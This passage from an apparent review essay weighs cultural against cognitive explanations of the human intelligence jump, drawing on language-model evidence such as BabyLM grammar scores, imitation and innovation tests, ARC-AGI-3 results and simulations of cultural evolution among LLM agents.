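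The natural cases support the first half of this prediction, since both the Polar Inuit and the Japanese quickly took up techniques from outside. The second half is less certain, because decades later the Polar Inuit were still building the kind of kayak their visitors had introduced, whereas the Japanese went on to design their own aircraft. Japan had a large population and new schools, so it could keep adding to the techniques it had received.

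A reply in the same discussion argues the opposite, that the existing stock makes a sudden jump more likely, because small differences in the ability to learn can compound over time. A system that cannot tell good ideas from bad might gain little from reading the whole internet, then gain a great deal once it can. Another contributor distinguishes data from culture by imagining a world in 1500 where people had been recording everything they did for thousands of years. An AI system trained on those records would have plenty of data but could not learn from them science that nobody had discovered.

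The reply offers little evidence that such a threshold exists for AI. But the models of cultural accumulation also contain thresholds, so the idea can't be ruled out just because culture caused the human jump. Culture may have produced nearly all of the gain and still have depended on a small improvement in the learner. Pope's conclusion holds only if today's AI models are already past any such threshold, or if improvements in AI learners have only gradual effects.

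The cognitive explanation does not clearly predict a jump in AI either. Skulls and genes provide no good evidence of a single late change that suddenly made people much more intelligent. The human brain grew over millions of years, and any later changes in its organization may have been gradual too. The human record is therefore weak evidence that one small design change could suddenly make an AI system far more capable in every field.

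The record fits better with a learner that improved slowly until its culture began to sustain its own growth. Even then, people took tens of thousands of years to get from their first ornaments to farming. That pace is weak evidence of how fast a similar process would run in AI, because a human generation lasts decades and developers can train a new model in months.

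## Language models as evidence on the question

Developers who train language models unintentionally test the two explanations. They give a learner with no human brain, body or childhood much of what people have written, then see what it can do. The test resembles raising an ape among people, except that the model receives far more of human culture and is much less like a human than an ape is.

Results from language models bear most directly on claims about what a learner must inherit. A machine that learns grammar from text refutes the claim that nothing could learn it without a brain that evolved for the purpose. We can infer much less about how our ancestors came to have such abilities. People wrote the training text, so a model's success shows that a learner can recover an ability from text, but not whether the ability got there through individual cleverness or slow cultural accumulation.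 Failures are ambiguous too, because the text may lack what the model needed, or the model may have been unable to use it.

Cuskley, Woods and Flaherty (2024), in *The Limitations of Large Language Models for Understanding Human Language and Cognition*, argue that models alone tell us very little about how people acquire language or how it evolved. In their view, models resemble people only in what they produce. Children learn by interacting with others and using several senses at once, whereas models learn from vastly more text and little else. These differences are a good reason not to assume that models learn as children do. They matter less when the question is whether something is possible at all, because one successful learner of any kind shows that it is.

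### The argument that language carries intelligence

In *How important is language for human-like intelligence?* (2025), Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten use language models to defend something close to the cultural explanation. They suggest that learning language may be a large part of what makes a system intelligent, whereas AI researchers long treated language as a problem that a sufficiently intelligent system would solve.

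Their argument starts from the fact that words are compact. The word "seven" lets a person keep track of an exact quantity that is otherwise hard to hold in mind. Nicaraguan home signers, who lack a system of number words, have trouble with exact numbers. Words are also the work of many generations. Nearly every child can learn a system of number words that hardly anyone could invent. A vocabulary gives people thousands of such ready-made distinctions, which they can combine in new ways.

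A model that learns to predict text also picks up some knowledge of what the text describes. Counting words is enough to learn that "morning" often follows "good", but to predict the next word in a recipe or a medical case, it helps to represent what dough or a patient is likely to do. Lupyan and colleagues point out that models learned language with a general-purpose design that also works for classifying images. The models also acquired abilities that some theorists considered prerequisites for learning language, such as inferring what a speaker means beyond the literal words.

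Studies of people give more direct evidence. Deaf children who grow up without a conventional sign language struggle with some tasks that involve space or other people's beliefs. Adults who lose language after a stroke can have trouble with nonverbal reasoning tasks, or with recognizing that cherries and bricks are similar in color. In experiments, people learn a category more easily when it has a name.

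The neuroscientist Evelina Fedorenko and her colleagues conclude from brain scans that language is for communication and that thought does not depend on it. A particular network in the brain is active when people hear or read sentences, but not when they do arithmetic or think about other minds. Lupyan and colleagues reply that people may need language to develop an ability but not to use it later. For example, adults who lose language show no pronounced deficit in reasoning about other minds, but deaf children without a sign language have difficulty developing that ability.

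That reply is persuasive, but language models support it less than they seem to, because text contains facts, arguments and worked solutions as well as language. A model's ability to diagnose illnesses may come mostly from medical textbooks and very little from the concepts in ordinary words. Culture produced both the textbooks and the concepts, but the ability would be evidence that language itself is special only if it came from the concepts.

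Lupyan and colleagues describe a better test, comparing models trained on language with models trained only on other kinds of data. They predict that models trained without language could match much of what animals do but would do poorly at analogies, reasoning about other minds and skills unrelated to survival. They do not report such a comparison. Their argument also requires a "sufficiently powerful" learner, so cognitive change remains a possible explanation.

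### What the learner contributes

Learners can get very different amounts from the same text. A program that only counted which word follows which could process a whole library and still be unable to answer a question about any book in it. Size also matters among language models. In *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026) compared small models on a grammar test and found that performance was related to model size, though less so when the models had more training text.

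Children need far less language than models do. By the age of five they have heard about 50 million words, and several studies find that they process grammar much as adults do. Developers typically train large models on trillions of words, and even one trillion is 20,000 times what a five-year-old has heard.

An annual contest called BabyLM tests how far better design can close this gap. Entrants train a model on no more than 10 million or 100 million words. The larger amount is roughly what an English-speaking child hears by age 12, according to *Filling in the Mechanisms* (2026). One of the main tests, BLiMP, has 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in a single point of grammar, such as "the dogs bark" and "the dogs barks". A model gets a pair right if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability, so guessing would score 50 percent. The table shows some of the scores Bazin and colleagues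 collected.

| Learner | Words in the training text | Correct (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| MiniBERTa | 10 million | 73 |
| GPT-2 | 100 million | 75 |
| ELC-BERT | 10 million | 80 |
| GPT-BERT | 10 million | 81 |
| GPT-BERT | 100 million | 86 |
| Individual people | | about 90 |

ELC-BERT beat GPT-2 with a tenth of the text, which suggests that the design of the learner matters a lot. GPT-2 predicts each word from the words before it, while ELC-BERT fills gaps using the words on both sides. People have to follow speech in order, so ELC-BERT is less like a person in this respect. Repetition may also explain part of its lead, because the early BabyLM contests let entrants train their models on the same text as many times as they liked.

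Models do much worse on some constructions that linguists consider especially revealing. To turn "The boy who is smiling is tall" into a question, an English speaker moves the second "is" to the front. A learner that moved the first "is" would produce "Is the boy who smiling is tall?" GPT-2 models trained on 10 to 50 million words did barely better than chance at forming questions, and more text did not help.

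Researchers disagree about how to interpret these results. Wilcox (2025), the organizers' account of the first contest, concludes that models can learn robust generalizations about language from a human-sized amount of text, though not yet in a psychologically plausible way. Bazin and colleagues emphasize that no model trained on 100 million words or fewer consistently performs at a human level. They conclude that the models have neither refuted nor confirmed the idea that children inherit constraints specific to language. The high BLiMP scores support Wilcox (2025) and the failures on questions support Bazin and colleagues, so the need for inherited constraints may vary from one part of grammar to another.

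The latest full results come from the third contest, in November 2025. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best entries changed the model's architecture or how it was trained. The most popular approach was to present the training text in a planned order, often from simple to complex, but it was not the most effective.

The organizers also found that models trained on so little text could not reliably learn a new task from a few examples in a prompt, which large models often can do. Charpentier and colleagues cite earlier work in which the internal mechanism for this appeared only after a model had processed 2.5 to 5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Training text therefore gives a language model part of its ability to learn. This roughly parallels Heyes's idea that children acquire some of their learning skills from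 their culture, though a child needs far less exposure.

Children might need fewer words than language models because they also see things, handle objects and have people who answer them. BabyLM has so far given this idea little support. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) reports that no entry that learned from a teacher model beat those in the main 100-million-word contest, and no entry trained on images as well as text beat the organizers' own models. But few teams entered those contests, and captioned photographs are a poor substitute for a child's experience. The organizers have moved both approaches into the main contest for the fourth round, which ends in late October 2026.

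Two further differences make it hard to say how efficient children are. Current rules let a model go over its text about ten times, so a model limited to 100 million words can process a billion in total. A child hears each sentence once, though she may remember it. But Choshen and colleagues note that, by some estimates, a child's brain has more computation available than these small models use. Children may learn from fewer words partly because their brains do more computation on each one.

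The comparison is still good evidence that human learners contribute something important, but it does not establish that this contribution is what separates us from other apes. Kanzi, a bonobo, learned to use symbols after hearing far less language than developers use to train a large model. Large models learn much less efficiently than he did, yet they end up learning much more. Efficiency with data is therefore a poor guide to how much of a culture a learner can eventually absorb, and apes may share much of the human advantage over machines.

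### Imitation and innovation

The human jump required people to add to their culture as well as absorb it. In *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation*, the psychologists Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023) argued that language models could absorb a culture but not add to it. They treated models as a cultural technology, as Farrell and colleagues did later. They argued that innovation depends on learning about the world by acting in it and revising one's beliefs, and that nothing in a model's training on text was designed for that.

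Researchers tested the distinction by giving a series of problems to 42 children aged three to seven, 30 adults and several models. In one problem, participants had to choose an object for drawing a circle without a compass. The choices were a ruler, which people associate with compasses; a round-bottomed teapot, which would work; and a stove. In a separate imitation task, participants chose the object that went best with the compass.

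| Participants | Imitation: object associated with the usual tool (percent) | Innovation: object that would work (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 88 | 85 |
| Adults | 85 | 96 |
| GPT-4 | 83 | 76 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 73 | 59 |
| Claude | 70 | 58 |
| FLAN-T5 | 75 | 46 |
| text-davinci-003 | 60 | 9 |

Every model did worse when it had to find an unusual use for an object. One model scored 9 percent, far below the 33 percent that guessing would give, so it evidently tended to pick the object it associated with the missing tool. But GPT-4 was already only nine points behind the children. Picking a teapot from a list of three objects is also much easier than thinking of one without the list.

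Their other test used a "blicket detector", a virtual machine that lights up and plays music when the right block or combination of blocks is on it. The made-up word and unfamiliar machine prevent participants from relying on what they have heard from others. Four-year-olds tried out the blocks and discovered how the machine worked. Language models received the children's observations in words and could not infer the correct rule. Some cited the researchers' earlier papers on blickets as the source of their answers.

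The models had to reason from secondhand reports, whereas the children chose their own experiments, so the comparison is a poor measure of reasoning alone. But it fits Yiu and colleagues' argument that choosing and carrying out experiments is part of what text cannot supply.

These results describe the models of 2023. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark released in March 2026, poses a problem much like the blicket detector. It places a player in unfamiliar, game-like environments without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. People can solve all of the environments, but at release the best of the leading AI models scored about 0.5 percent. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, September 2026) reports two scores for OpenAI's newest model, 62.7 percent and 99.9 percent.

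The two scores date from the same day and differ because of the harness, the software that connects a model to a task and manages the information the model sees. The lower score comes from the standard harness that the foundation uses to compare models from different companies. The higher one comes from a harness with features that OpenAI designed for managing the model's context. The 37-point difference shows that a model's performance depends on the tools around it, as a person's arithmetic depends on having pencil and paper. Either score shows that AI systems built around language models can now discover the rules of an unfamiliar system by experimenting.

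Mathematics allows a more demanding test, because a model cannot solve an open problem by recalling a published answer. Epoch AI, a research organization, gave GPT-6 Astra a fixed budget for its FrontierMath Erdős run, and the model solved 2 of 68 open problems. These solutions refute the claim that such systems never produce anything new, even if they combine known methods, as much human invention does. The low rate is harder to interpret, since people had left these problems unsolved and no group of mathematicians attempted the same set on the same budget.

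Neither result shows how much innovation a model can get from pretraining alone. Current models are much larger than those of 2023, and developers now follow pretraining with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. A system can also search through many possible solutions before it answers. Reinforcement learning and search both involve trying ideas and keeping the better ones, a part of how knowledge grows that pretraining lacks.

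Yiu and colleagues anticipated this difficulty. They could not tell whether GPT-4 did better than other models because it had learned from images or because people had rated its answers during later training. They also said that systems which learn by acting might discover things more as children do, although the ones they tried were still very limited. GPT-6 Astra's success therefore counts against a broad claim that AI cannot innovate, but is compatible with their narrower suspicion that text and images are not enough. To test that suspicion, researchers would need versions of one model that differ only in reinforcement learning, only in search or only in size.

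### Adding to a culture

Even a system that can invent may not take part in culture. Bakshi gives the example of a model that has learned from centuries of court decisions but has never settled a dispute or written an opinion that later judges cited and refined. It has inherited the legal tradition without contributing to it. Bakshi thought that no system in use in early 2026 took part in culture in this sense, but acknowledged that it is harder to show that general intelligence requires participation than that it requires the products of culture. If mathematicians check a model's solution to an open problem and build on it, however, the model has added to shared knowledge, although people still decided that the problem mattered.

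Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues (2024), in *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence*, explain why a system cannot keep advancing on inherited knowledge alone. A system that had learned everything people knew before the double-slit experiment, which helped lead to quantum physics, could not have predicted its result. It would have needed new data. A model can generate its own text, but training naively on it tends to eliminate rare cases and make the data poorer. Copying other agents does not solve the problem either, because whatever an agent copies must already exist. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues propose that continual innovation comes from groups whose members compete, cooperate and change one another's circumstances, though they say artificial groups of the time had not achieved it.

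Simple groups of language models show what can happen when agents pass stories on without a reason to improve them. In *Cultural evolution in populations of Large Language Models* (2024), Perez, Léger and colleagues arranged 50 agents in a chain, in which each rewrote the story it received from the one before. The stories changed in bursts separated by periods of near-perfect copying, and from about the 14th agent to the 41st they stayed within a narrow range of themes. In groups of ten agents, the stories became more alike over time, fastest when every agent could read every other agent's work. These preliminary simulations measured similarity, so they don't show whether the stories got better. But if progress depends on differences between learners, as it does in Henrich's model, growing similarity would hinder it.

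Cook (2024), in *Artificial Generational Intelligence*, reports that agents trained by reinforcement learning can accumulate improvements over generations. Successive generations could learn from earlier ones as well as from their own experience, and later generations improved on earlier ones when training balanced the two. In one version of the experiment, the gains built up in what agents learned during a task, without any change to their networks, which is roughly like accumulating knowledge. In the other, the gains built up in the trained networks, which is more like accumulating skill.

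Boyd and colleagues consider this combination necessary for human culture, and Cook's agents achieved it without anything like a human brain. That makes it less likely that accumulation itself requires a uniquely human kind of thought. But reinforcement learning rewards agents for behavior worth keeping, whereas people in the Middle Stone Age often had to judge for themselves which behavior to keep.
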